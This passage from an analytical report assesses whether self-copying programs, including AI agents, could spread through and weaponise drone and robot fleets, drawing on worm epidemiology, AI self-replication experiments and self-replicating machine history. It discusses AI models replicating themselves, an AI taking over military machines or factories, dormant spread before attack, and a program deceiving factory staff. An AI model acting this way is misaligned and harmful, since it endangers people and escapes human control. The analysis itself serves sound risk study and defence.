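A program aimed at weapons would face a similar problem. Its author would need detailed knowledge of the drone's controls and probably a real drone to test the program on. A state could get both by capturing an enemy weapon. An AI agent might do some of this adaptation more cheaply, as Serio expects, but it would still struggle to test commands for a secret weapon it had never encountered. Stuxnet also only had to break centrifuges by making them spin at the wrong speed, which is simpler than making a drone search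 for people.

### Military drones in 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed that malicious software took control of a military drone in 2025 or 2026 and made it attack. Armies rarely admit such failures, so the lack of confirmation is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than it would be for consumer products. Attacks on the equipment and software around the drones, however, have become public.

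In July 2025, Russian developers who adapt Chinese consumer drones for the war in Ukraine said that hackers had broken into the servers that distribute their firmware. The hackers displayed false messages on the terminals that soldiers use to install the firmware, and the terminals stopped working. The developers said the firmware was unaltered, but they had an obvious reason to say so, and outsiders could not check. If they were right, the incident delayed new drones but did not infect any.

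The same year, posts on Russian social media claimed that some captured Ukrainian drones contained software meant to damage the computers Russians connected them to, or to stop Russians from reusing the drones. Press reports repeated these claims without independent confirmation. If the claims are true, the software is an example of a program crossing from a drone to a computer. A soldier who reprograms captured drones might then connect the same computer to his own drones.

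Both armies also jam drones and send them false satellite navigation signals. This interference puts no code on the drone and cannot copy itself to another one, though people often call it hacking because it can make a drone crash or fly the wrong way.

### What stands between a worm and a weapon

Differences between machines give them some protection. A drone's flight controller, the small computer that adjusts its motors, uses a different processor and software from an office computer, so a program written for one will not run on the other. Armies that buy thousands of identical drones lose this protection within the fleet, because a program that runs on one drone can run on the rest.

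Makers can also sign their updates, using a secret key to add a code to each one. The device rejects any update whose code does not match. This works only if the check is sound. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that could let an unauthorised person alter Unitree's firmware updates without the robots rejecting them. The flaw affected all of the company's products as of 26 February 2026. According to the entry, there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

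Factory-made munitions usually have a further barrier between the computer and the explosive, a separate arming device that keeps the charge safe until certain physical conditions occur, such as the acceleration of a launch. An infected computer could not arm such a munition on the ground. Soldiers who attach explosives to cheap drones often use much simpler switches, some of which the flight controller can operate.

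Most robots have no weapon at all. A rough formula, an illustration rather than a published model, shows how much this matters:

usable weapons = infected machines × m × w × t

Here m is the share of infected machines whose movement the program can control, w is the share of those with a weapon it can fire, and t is the share of those on which it can also select targets. If a worm infected a million household and office devices, with m at 1 per cent, w at 0.1 per cent and t at 50 per cent, it would have five usable weapons. If a program instead worked on one of the 200 armed drones in the farmland fleet, all three shares would be close to 1 for the whole fleet, and it would have about 200 usable weapons. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a worm aimed at one armed fleet is a greater danger than one that infects everything it can.

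### The size problem

More intelligent programs are harder to fit on a drone. The table lists the sizes of five programs and how long each would take to send at one megabit per second, roughly the speed of a good Bluetooth connection.

| Program | Approximate size | Time to send | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 0.5 megabytes | 4 seconds | Windows computers |
| Small image-recognition model | 5 megabytes | 40 seconds | A drone with an added computer |
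| Language model with 9 billion parameters, compressed | 4.5 gigabytes | 10 hours | A drone with a powerful added computer, slowly |
| Largest model that copied itself in the Palisade experiment | 119 gigabytes | 11 days | A server with data-centre processors |
| GLM-5.2 | More than 1 terabyte | More than 3 months | Several such processors working together |

A simple flight controller typically has one or two megabytes of storage, most of it occupied by the flight software. Even the image-recognition model needs a second computer on board, which many small drones lack. The 4.5 gigabytes is the model's size if engineers compress each of its parameters, or weights, to half a byte.

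Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported on Anthropic's television-box experiments in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They found that a model of this size could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. But only much larger models could complete every step of replication, and those are too big for a drone.

A small model would also be too slow to set itself up on a drone. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that the nine-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host at the speed of the television boxes, while a camera drone's battery lasts 45 minutes at best. A drone could carry a faster computer, but the added weight and power use would shorten its flight. Combining many weak devices helps little. Anthropic calculated that two million television boxes would provide about as much computing capacity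 as 40 data-centre processors.

One solution is a small, fixed program like Stuxnet. Finding and striking a target does not require a language model. The drones at Zaporizhzhia apparently did it with image recognition. A fixed program can be just as deadly in the situation it was written for, but like any conventional worm, it cannot adapt.

The other solution is to keep the large model on a server and send orders to the drones. The worm built by Guan and colleagues used stronger machines in this way. Jamming the signal or unplugging the server would cut the drones off. Delay is also a problem, since a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres while it waits five seconds for an answer. The server could choose the area and the type of target, but the drone would need its own software for the final approach.

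An attacker could also combine the two. A large model on a server could study a captured or infected drone, write a small program for it, and send only that. The drones would then no longer need the model, so finding the server would not stop the copies already in the air. Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention. A half-megabyte program would not. The size problem is therefore a good reason to doubt that a highly capable AI could run on a swarm of small drones, but such an AI might still do harm through them.

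### The connectivity trade-off

Scharre advises against removing a weapon's radio link. The link can carry an infection, but it can also carry an order recalling the weapon. The comparison below is an inference from the cases above, and no experiment has tested it on weapons.

| The weapon's links | Can an infection reach it after launch? | Can the operator recall it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way link that also carries software | Yes | Yes, unless jamming or the infection blocks the order |
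| No link at any time after launch | Very unlikely | No |
| Receiver for a stop signal only, wired to a separate power cut-off | Very unlikely | Yes, unless jamming blocks the signal |

Connecting consumer products to the cloud can expose them to remote attack, but it can also let their makers repair them remotely. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher who extracted the digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could use it to send commands to other people's vacuums through the maker's cloud service. The company then fixed the fault on its own servers, so owners did not have to install anything. Unitree's July repair worked the same way. If those machines had been completely isolated, neither fault could have spread through the cloud, but someone would have had to visit each machine to fix any fault already inside it.

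However, an operator can lose control of a weapon that is still connected. The Vision 60 flaw that could shut out the real operator would leave the robot connected to an attacker. An infected weapon might also keep receiving messages but ignore the recall order. The stop-signal receiver in the last row of the table avoids this problem because it cannot install software and the main program cannot override it. Jamming could still block the signal, and an enemy who learned the signal could switch off the whole fleet, which is one reason an army might refuse to fit the receiver.

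Serio adds that even when a machine obeys, cutting its power can be dangerous if it is in the middle of a task. He recommends bringing the robot or vehicle to a safe state first and restricting its contact with the rest of the fleet. An armed drone over a town has no obviously safe state, because if it loses power it falls with its explosive still attached.

### How an infection could get around isolation

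The trade-off no longer holds when a weapon is connected long enough to be infected but is cut off by the time anyone wants to recall it. Many drones exchange data with a ground station before launch and then fly through jamming. A program that entered at the ground station could stay inactive until the link dropped, so the operators would see no fault while they could still intervene. The drones at Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, but an infection could still have come with the software installed on them beforehand.

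A robot may already have a weakness when it is sold. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that researchers found an undisclosed remote-access service in a Unitree product. Makris, one of the researchers, could not tell whether the company had put it there for surveillance or had just been careless. Either way, cutting the robot's internet connection blocks that route but does not remove anything else the maker or a supplier may have installed.

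Updates are a more efficient route, because the army delivers the program to every weapon. Signatures protect against changes made to an update on the way, but not against changes made before the maker signs it. In 2020, the American company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had altered its network management software in this way, and up to 18,000 customers had installed the altered version. The attack on the Russian firmware servers came close to this point in a drone fleet's supply chain. Armies can limit the damage by updating a few drones first and waiting, although a program that stays inactive until a certain date would pass this test.

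Short-range links could carry an infection between weapons that have no connection to any wider network. UniBLEed needed only Bluetooth for its last step, and drones that fly as a swarm have to exchange messages. The amount of data they can transfer depends on how long they stay in range. If one drone flies past another at a relative speed of 20 metres per second, and their link works up to 50 metres, they have about five seconds. At one megabit per second, they could transfer about 0.6 megabytes in that time. A program the size of Stuxnet would just fit, while the 4.5-gigabyte language model would need about 7,000 such passes. Drones parked side by side at a ground station could stay in range all night and transfer far more.

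## When copying outruns removal

A program copying itself through a fleet spreads only if each infected machine infects more than one other, on average, before technicians clean it or it explodes. Epidemiologists apply the same rule to diseases. Researchers have compared the rule with real outbreaks of computer worms, but for robots they have only models and a few small tests.

### Spread from neighbour to neighbour

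Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, models how a worm would spread through a group of robots. Each robot is a point, and a line joins two robots if they are within Bluetooth range of each other or share a network. Mathematicians call such a map a graph. The chance that a healthy robot becomes infected during a short time Δt is

P = 1 − ∏ (1 − β × S × Δt)

The symbol ∏ means that the brackets for all the robots in range are multiplied together. For each robot, S is 1 if it is infected and 0 if not. The rate β is the number of successful attempts per second that an infected robot makes on one neighbour. If β is 0.1 and a robot has two infected neighbours, the chance that both fail to infect it within a second is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the chance of infection is 19 per cent.

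Sabouri puts β at 0.1 to 0.5 under favourable conditions for UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots. That range is probably too high for real spread, since the published demonstration only restarted a robot.

Sabouri also proposes that defenders aim to limit a worm to one additional robot in the first 30 seconds. They would have to detect the infection in less than 1/β seconds and isolate the robot within another ten. These times seem too long for robots that stand close together. If β is 0.1, detection and isolation could take almost 20 seconds, and by then each neighbour would have about an 86 per cent chance of being infected. With six neighbours in range, about five would have the worm.

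### The reproduction number

Sabouri's formula has no term for cleaning infected robots, so every robot connected to an infected one eventually catches the worm. *Worm Epidemics in Wireless Adhoc Networks* (2007) models devices that pass messages directly to their neighbours, and includes a rate at which patching makes infected devices immune. A model of weapons also needs a term for drones that explode, because they can't infect anything else.

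If all the machines are alike and mix freely, these ingredients give a simple formula for the reproduction number R, the average number of new hosts that one infected host produces:

R = b × k / (g + d)

Here b is the rate at which an infected host infects each vulnerable machine in its reach, k is the number of such machines, g is the cleaning rate, and d is the rate at which attacks destroy or use up hosts. While most machines are healthy, a host infects b × k others per hour and stays active for an average of 1/(g + d) hours.

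The table illustrates this with assumed numbers. In each case b is 0.05 an hour, k is 6 and g is 0.1 an hour, and only the rate at which attacks use up hosts changes.

| Hosts lost to attacks (d) | Average time a host stays active | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 3 | About 94% of the fleet catches the program |
| 0.1 an hour | 5 hours | 1.5 | About 58% catches it |
| 0.2 an hour | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 | The outbreak can no longer take off |
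| 0.5 an hour | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.5 | One infected machine leads to about two in all |

The 94 per cent comes from a standard equation, z = 1 − e^(−R × z), where z is the share of machines that ever become infected. The equation assumes that cleaned machines become immune. If they could be reinfected, the outbreak would not end by itself, and about two-thirds of the fleet would be infected at any one time. When R is 0.5, each infected machine infects half a new one on average, so the total, including the original machine, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2.

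Individual machines vary widely around these averages. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) found that in a large outbreak about half of all infected hosts infect no others, a quarter infect one, and a small number infect many. Luck therefore matters at the start. Even when R is 3, a program that starts on one machine has about a one in three chance of dying out before it takes hold, although an attacker could reduce this risk by starting on several machines.

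The same study's method implies that the average copy in an outbreak of 359,000 machines would be about 12 generations from the original. Conventional worms can sustain that many generations because every copy is identical. This is harder for programs built on language models, since the longest chain in the experiments by Guan and colleagues had seven generations.

### Why killing slows the spread

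In the illustration, the program spreads through nearly the whole fleet if it never attacks. If each drone attacks after an average of two hours, the program infects about two machines before dying out. Attacks by one-way drones limit the spread because each attack destroys a drone that could have infected others. A program that attacks as soon as it finds a target might therefore do less damage than the fault in the farmland example, which was in all 200 drones from the start.

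This limit applies only when the machines that explode are also the ones that spread the program. In the farmland example, the ground stations do most of the spreading and survive every attack, so they could keep infecting new drones until none are left. A robot with a gun also survives its attacks, and could continue them until it runs out of ammunition or someone destroys it.

### Spreading first and attacking later

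A program could also avoid the limit by spreading quietly and attacking later. While it only copies itself, d is zero and R returns to 3.

However, a program that waits before attacking loses machines as people clean them. In the illustration, 94 per cent of the fleet catches the program at some point, but no more than about 30 per cent has it at the same moment. In a fleet of 200 drones, an attack at the peak would use about 60. Quiet spread is dangerous mainly because people clean machines less often when they haven't noticed the program. With a cleaning rate of 0.01 an hour instead of 0.1, R rises to 30 and about 85 per cent of the fleet, or 170 drones, is infected at the peak.

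Worms have long worked in phases. Code Red, which infected Microsoft web servers in 2001, followed a monthly schedule. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, describes how it spread from the 1st to the 19th, flooded the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant. An unrelated worm, CodeRedII, waited a day on each new host before spreading, so an owner who noticed the suspicious traffic and checked the records from around that time would find nothing unusual.

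A delay also gives defenders time to find a copy and study it. Two employees of the security company eEye disassembled Code Red overnight, a week before its attack was due. According to *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001), the attack was then trivially easy to disable because the worm targeted a fixed numerical address instead of the site's name and first checked that the site was responding there. A drone program with a fixed attack date could fail similarly if somebody found it early enough.

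A very fast worm might leave no such opportunity. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) studied an outbreak that infected most of its victims within ten minutes. They warned that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped spreading at that point and stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines to do harm later. They thought that just identifying the attack would then have taken hours or days, and that many infected machines might never have been found.

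### Code Red and Slammer

| Outbreak | Speed | Extent | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | Doubled about every 37 minutes | 359,000 computers in under 14 hours | Targets ran short, then a built-in stop time |
| Slammer, January 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | At least 75,000 computers, most of them within 10 minutes | Overloaded networks, then a lack of targets |

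The original version of Code Red spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order. On 19 July a new version appeared that used the same flaw and was almost identical, except that each copy chose its own random addresses. At its peak it infected more than 2,000 computers a minute. The change raised k in the formula because new copies no longer spent time on machines that earlier copies had already tried.

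Cleaning infected computers made almost no difference on that first day. Microsoft had released a patch more than three weeks earlier, but few owners had installed it. Moore, Shannon and Brown checked a random sample of the infected machines every day. In the last week of July, the share with the patch grew by only 1.5 percentage points a day. If patching had been the only way to remove the worm, its doubling time would imply an R of more than 1,000. Restarting a computer also removed Code Red, but the computer could be reinfected immediately. Even if every owner had restarted once a day, R would have been about 28.

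The outbreak ended at midnight because the worm's author had set it to stop spreading then. The worm started spreading again on 1 August and infected about 275,000 machines in a day, probably fewer than before because more owners had installed the repair. The share of machines with the repair rose sharply, from 32 to 64 per cent, only after the worm returned.

Slammer spread much faster than Code Red because the whole worm, at 376 bytes, fitted into one packet of data and didn't have to wait for a reply from its target. It could send copies as fast as the infected computer's connection allowed, whereas Code Red had to wait for replies, so network delay limited its speed. After about three minutes, Slammer's traffic had filled so many connections that its growth slowed.

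Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic. This was easy because the worm used a channel that few important services needed, but by then almost every vulnerable computer was infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, yet the congestion alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

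Before Slammer, experts did not consider populations of fewer than about 20,000 computers very vulnerable, because a worm that tries random internet addresses would seldom find a vulnerable machine among them. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Many drone fleets are smaller still, but their size gives them little protection if the program starts inside the fleet, where most of the machines it can reach are vulnerable.

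Both outbreaks show that when R is very high, people responding by hand can't stop the initial growth. Most of the cleaning happens afterwards and can take years, as it did with Conficker. The two outbreaks infected ordinary computers, so they don't show that a weapon's program could spread as fast.

### The smart-lamp threshold

A worm that spreads only between neighbouring devices needs them to be close enough together. *IoT Goes Nuclear* (Ronen, O’Flynn and colleagues, 2016) estimated that a worm in radio-controlled Philips Hue lamps would die out if a city the size of Paris, about 105 square kilometres, had fewer than about 15,000 of them placed at random. Above that number, the worm would spread from a single lamp to the whole city within minutes.

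The estimate comes from percolation theory, which studies when scattered points form one large connected group. Fifteen thousand lamps in 105 square kilometres is about 143 per square kilometre. If we assume, for illustration, that each lamp's signal reaches 100 metres, the average lamp has about 4.5 others in range. When machines mix freely, a worm keeps spreading if each host infects slightly more than one other. Lamps need more neighbours than this because those neighbours are often in range of each other, so many attempts reach lamps that already have the worm.

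The figure of 15,000 is a calculation based on a method of infection that Ronen and colleagues tested on real lamps. They did not release a worm in a city. They took over lamps in their own building from a car more than 70 metres away, and made lamps in an office block flicker with equipment on a drone that started 350 metres away. After working out a secret key that Philips used to protect updates for its lamps, they also installed altered software on a lamp. Philips fixed the takeover flaw after the researchers reported it, which lowered the infection rate without changing the number of lamps.

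Defenders can use the same threshold. *Safeguarding the IoT from Malware Epidemics* (2020) proves, for a model of connected household and industrial devices, that large-scale spread stops at a critical density of firewalls. Defenders need to protect only enough devices to break the network into small groups. But unlike a lamp, an infected drone could fly between groups and reconnect them.

### What the simple formula leaves out

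The formula for R treats every contact as a new chance to infect. In a real fleet, a drone may have the same six neighbours all day, and it can infect each of them only once. With b at 0.05 and g at 0.1, an infected drone passes the program to a given neighbour before someone cleans it about one time in three. The original drone therefore infects two others on average, and later ones infect about 1.7, because one of their six neighbours is the drone that infected them. If the neighbours are also neighbours of each other, the number is lower still. An R of 3 is therefore too high for drones that stay in fixed groups, although a ground station that serves every group could undo much of this protection.

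Differences in hardware lower k. If only three of the six machines in reach have the flaw, R falls from 3 to 1.5, and the share of the whole fleet infected falls by more than two-thirds, from 94 to about 29 per cent. Separate credentials can also limit spread between identical machines. Sabouri notes that Boston Dynamics' Spot has a separate cryptographic key for each robot, while Unitree's robots have had credentials that worked across a whole fleet. A worm that obtained one Spot's key could not use it on another.

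The cleaning rate also changes during an outbreak and differs between owners. By 14 August 2001, owners in Britain had repaired about 66 per cent of the machines Code Red had infected there the previous month, compared with 13 per cent in China. An outbreak can therefore end in one fleet and continue in another, then return to the first if the machines there are still vulnerable.

Attackers now often have a way to exploit a flaw before a patch is available. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a database in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The data include only the small share of flaws that attackers exploited, so they don't show that every new flaw is exploited immediately. Most of the decline came before AI agents could exploit flaws.

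Defenders can use AI agents too, which would raise g and lower b. Mayoral-Vilches reports 23 contests in which defending agents repaired 54 per cent of the flaws, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28 per cent of cases. But the defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion. An army would need the computers that control its weapons to meet both conditions.

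An adaptive program would also change b. Guan and colleagues saw their experimental worm modify its own code several times after it failed to break into a machine or copy itself. A repair might lower the infection rate only until the program found another way in, so R could fall below 1 and later rise above it again.

### Containment in robot fleets

Sabouri found that existing security systems treat each robot as an isolated machine and have no coordinated way to quarantine part of a fleet. Two 2026 tests address parts of this problem, but neither involved a worm spreading through a fleet.

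Mayoral-Vilches tested an AI-driven defender on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii robotic lawn mower. An AI agent attacked each robot with and without the defender. The attacker achieved 79 per cent of its objectives on the humanoid without the defender and 14 per cent with it. On the mower, its success rate fell from 75 to 8 per cent. While the defender was running, the attacker never gained full control of the humanoid or overrode the mower's safety limits. If the infection rate b fell by the same proportion as the attacker's success rate on the humanoid, an R of 3 would drop to about 0.5, which is low enough to end an outbreak.

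That conversion is only a rough guide, because achieving an attack objective isn't the same as infecting another robot. Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, the company that makes the defender. The paper describes the response times it gives, under 8 and 12 seconds, as illustrative. An independent test on many robots at once would be much stronger evidence.

*Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026) tested quarantine in a group of robots. The researchers told the system that three robots were infected, and it moved them to a separate part of the network within one cycle of its security rules. The remaining robots and their main controller continued to work. This is good evidence that automatic isolation can be fast and selective, but the test did not measure detection, which is likely to be harder. The rules also ran on a network gateway, so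 they would probably not stop an infection that passes directly between robots by Bluetooth.

The quarantine blocked connections in both directions, including the main controller's attempt to contact one of the isolated robots. This is a minor inconvenience for a warehouse robot, but an armed robot in the same position could no longer receive an order to stop.

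## Whether robots could build more robots

A program that takes over armed machines is limited by their number and their ammunition. Machines that could build copies of themselves would escape that limit, at least until they ran out of materials or energy. This is logically possible, but no robot yet comes close to making all its own parts. Someone who wanted more weapons would probably find it easier to take over a factory that already makes them.

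### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann began to study how a machine could build a copy of itself. One objection was that the machine would need a complete description of itself. Because the description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on endlessly.

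*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a NASA study report (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes von Neumann's design for a machine that builds a copy of itself. He imagined the machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with its instructions on a memory tape. The machine picks up a part and throws it back if the tape doesn't call for it. It joins the right parts until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because the machine copies it directly instead of building it from instructions.

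Von Neumann later worked out a more rigorous version on an infinite grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He proved that a pattern of squares can build a copy of itself.

The proof shows that a self-replicating machine is logically possible, but not that anyone can build one out of metal. The spare parts in von Neumann's sea are ready-made and freely available. He pointed out that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. A report that a robot has copied itself therefore means little without a list of the parts the robot started with.

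### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts that a self-copying machine or factory can make. The NASA team also applied the term to energy and information, because a factory that can make every part still needs enough power and a way to control each step.

Closing one gap can open others. A robot that needs ball bearings needs a machine to make them, and that machine has parts of its own. Suppose each part in a design requires, on average, q new parts in the machinery that makes it, and each of those requires q more. The total is then

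total parts = original parts ÷ (1 − q)

If a design starts with 100 parts, the complete system has 200 parts when q is 0.5 and 1,000 when q is 0.9. When q is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends, so full closure is impossible. The world's industry as a whole makes all its own machines, so a large enough system can achieve closure, at least with people working in it. The NASA team did not know how small such a system could be.

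Even very high closure may not be enough. Suppose 10 machines can copy themselves and their number doubles every 30 days. After a year there are

10 × 2^(365/30) ≈ 46,000

But if each machine needs one imported chip, and there are 500 chips in store, the machines can build only 500 more. They reach that limit after about 170 days. After that, they can build only as fast as new chips arrive. If a supplier delivers 100 chips a month, they can build 100 machines a month, however many machines are idle. If chips run out first, machines that make 99 of their 100 parts stop at the same point as machines that make only half.

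### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 NASA study is the most detailed early attempt to turn the theory into engineering. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace it to a workshop the year before, which had considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. With 100 tons of equipment to start with, an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years to make them, while a factory that first made copies of itself would need less than 20.

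The team designed a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon, lay down a floor, put up solar panels, mine the soil and build a copy of itself in a year. The team's estimates of the seed's mass, which it described as crude, ranged from 63 to 146 tons.

Earlier studies had found that space factories that did not copy themselves could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. The remaining "vitamin parts", including microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, are light but hard to make and would have to come from Earth.

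The team's own calculation covered raw materials. To obtain all its elements, a factory built from 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery, and one that used the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less would supply more than 90 per cent of the material. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to accept 90 to 95 per cent closure and import the rest.

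These figures overstate how close the factory was to independence because they cover elements instead of finished parts. A factory that can extract silicon still cannot make a chip. Of the missing parts, chips would also be the biggest problem for a runaway weapon, which needs them to see and steer.

NASA's head, Robert Frosch, said in 1979 that engineers could develop a self-copying machine in a decade or so. He left when the government changed in 1981, and Freitas and Merkle report that the new leadership did not fund the project.

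The team also considered how people might stop such machines. A factory could have a counter that ends the copying after a set number of generations, or a receiver that cuts its main power on command. The team was less confident about machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons, which would include many military drones and ground vehicles. It warned that these might be hard to stop once they had started multiplying, and suggested building other machines to hunt them.

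It also described a problem with hardware safeguards. A machine that can build and repair its own kind can probably rewire itself too. A separate power cut-off or a sealed battery could restrain an ordinary runaway drone, but a robot with tools and spare parts might remove the cut-off or replace the battery.

### Robots that have assembled copies or grown

Freitas and Merkle describe how the NASA team planned to reach full replication in steps. A robot would begin by assembling a copy of itself from ready-made units, such as circuit cards and joints. Engineers would then replace those units with single chips, motors and bearings. Finally, the robot would build the machines that make the parts. The robots built so far have mostly attempted the first step, or something easier.

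*Self-reproducing machines*, a 2005 paper by Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams at Cornell University, describes a robot made of identical cubes. Each cube was about 10 centimetres wide, could swivel along a diagonal, and held on to other cubes with electromagnets, according to the university's account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). A stack of four cubes bent over, set one of its own cubes on the table, and added others on top. The unfinished copy helped by standing itself up. The process took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

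People placed complete cubes, each with its own motor and a copy of the program, at "feeding stations" within the robot's reach. The table supplied the power. The robot made none of its own parts, so its closure was zero. It was still an achievement in assembly, and the researchers were open about its dependence on its surroundings. One of them, Hod Lipson, regards self-replication as a matter of degree.

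The Cornell robot could assemble parts but not make them. The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, designed a cheap 3D printer that could print the plastic parts for another one. By the project's own count, early models could make about half of their parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. People supplied the motors, electronics, metal rods, heated nozzle and plastic, and assembled the new printer by hand. Turchin overstates what RepRap can do by listing it as a printer that "prints itself".

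*Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that could grow by picking up pieces. The pieces were motorised bars, 28 centimetres long with magnets at both ends, that could crawl and stretch to 43 centimetres. In the main experiment, six bars joined into flat shapes, which merged and folded into a pyramid. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope. In another test, a pyramid dropped a "dead" bar and replaced it with one it had found.

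The bars came closest to reproduction when a finished pyramid, standing on a platform, lifted a flat group of bars through a slot so that they could form a second pyramid. This worked in three of ten attempts with the final set-up.

People supplied whole bars with motors, controllers and charged batteries, and the materials for each bar cost more than 200 dollars. They also built the slopes, ledges and obstacles that the robots needed, and an operator controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment. When the researchers simulated bars that moved at random, no pyramid formed in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each. Wyder and colleagues think longer simulations would have produced one, and they may be right, but their physical robot succeeded only after many attempts in which they adjusted the course and the operator learned the controls. The experiment is therefore good evidence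 that robots can use each other's parts, but only weak evidence that they could do so unaided.

Taking parts from other robots cannot increase the number of parts, but it can keep more machines working. Suppose that in a fleet of 100 drones, 30 have broken motors and another 30 have dead batteries, so only 40 can fly. If robots could swap the parts, there would be enough good motors and batteries for 70. A runaway fleet with this ability would still shrink, but more slowly.

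### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described future machines the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, though Drexler added that they would run out of raw material long before that. He warned that tough, bacteria-like versions could escape, outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People called this the "grey goo" problem.

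In 2000, Robert Freitas, who had worked on the NASA study, calculated physical limits on how fast self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere. Machines that take apart plants and animals to copy themselves give off more heat the faster they work. He estimated that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would be easier to detect. His calculation makes the destruction of the world in a few days look much less plausible, but destruction over 20 months would still be a catastrophe, and people might detect the machines without being able to stop them.

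In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler himself argued that useful manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A factory could instead contain huge numbers of tiny machines fixed in place, working on chemicals that people supply. These machines could not move around, live off natural materials or evolve, so an accident in the factory could not turn into grey goo.

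This convincingly answers the fear of an accident, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate attempt. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could build a dangerous replicator, though it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to do it, and they wanted governments to prohibit it. They were more worried that countries would use advanced manufacturing to mass-produce ordinary weapons, which would be easier and more useful to an army.

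### Using a factory that already exists

A lunar factory has to copy itself because the Moon has no other industry, but drones can be made in ordinary factories on Earth. A factory that makes 1,000 drones a day would produce 46,000 in 46 days without building a second factory. The ten self-copying machines in the earlier illustration would need a year to make that many, even with unlimited chips. Turchin argues that an AI only somewhat more capable than people might not have time to invent its own means of production, so it would take over existing military machines instead.

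Some factories already need few people on the production line. Since the early 2000s, press reports have described a plant in Japan, run by the company FANUC, where robots build other robots for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. In March 2025 the American company Figure said its humanoid robots would help build more humanoids. These factories depend on materials and components from outside, and engineers have planned their work in detail.

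Drone production seems to have been less automated. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, and workers assembled many of them by hand in small workshops. In 2024, the Associated Press found teenage students and young women recruited from Africa working on the assembly lines at Alabuga, where Russia makes long-range attack drones. In January 2025, Anduril announced a very large weapons factory in Ohio, due to start production in 2026, and expected it to create more than 4,000 jobs. There appears to be no public account of a plant that turns raw materials into armed drones without people. Armies keep many details of production secret, but supplying a factory with no human workers would be hard to hide.

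| Input | Where people are still involved | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Specialised plants make them, often in another country, and people approve orders and shipments | A large stock, or suppliers that deliver without human approval |
| Motors | Most of the strong magnets they need come from China, which licenses some exports | Automated supply of magnets as well as motors |
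| Batteries | A few large companies make most of the cells, and people transport them | Automated deliveries that nobody checks |
| Explosives | Guarded sites make and store them, and soldiers often attach the charge near the front | Robots with access to the stores and the skill to fit charges |
| Assembly and repair | Workers connect parts, test drones and fix the production machines | Robots that can deal with faults nobody planned for |

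A shortage of any of these would stop production, as with the missing chip. In October 2024 China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio, which cut off its main supply of batteries. Skydio had a working factory and willing staff, but it had to limit customers to one battery per drone while it looked for other suppliers. A captured factory would have the same problem once its suppliers realised who was placing the orders. If it made 1,000 drones a day and had parts for two weeks, it could make 14,000 more before running out.

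### A factory whose staff do not know

A program might not need to replace human workers if it could deceive them. Employees of large companies often follow instructions from a computer system, and forged orders for parts could look like real ones. In wartime, secrecy and urgency would make staff less likely to ask questions.

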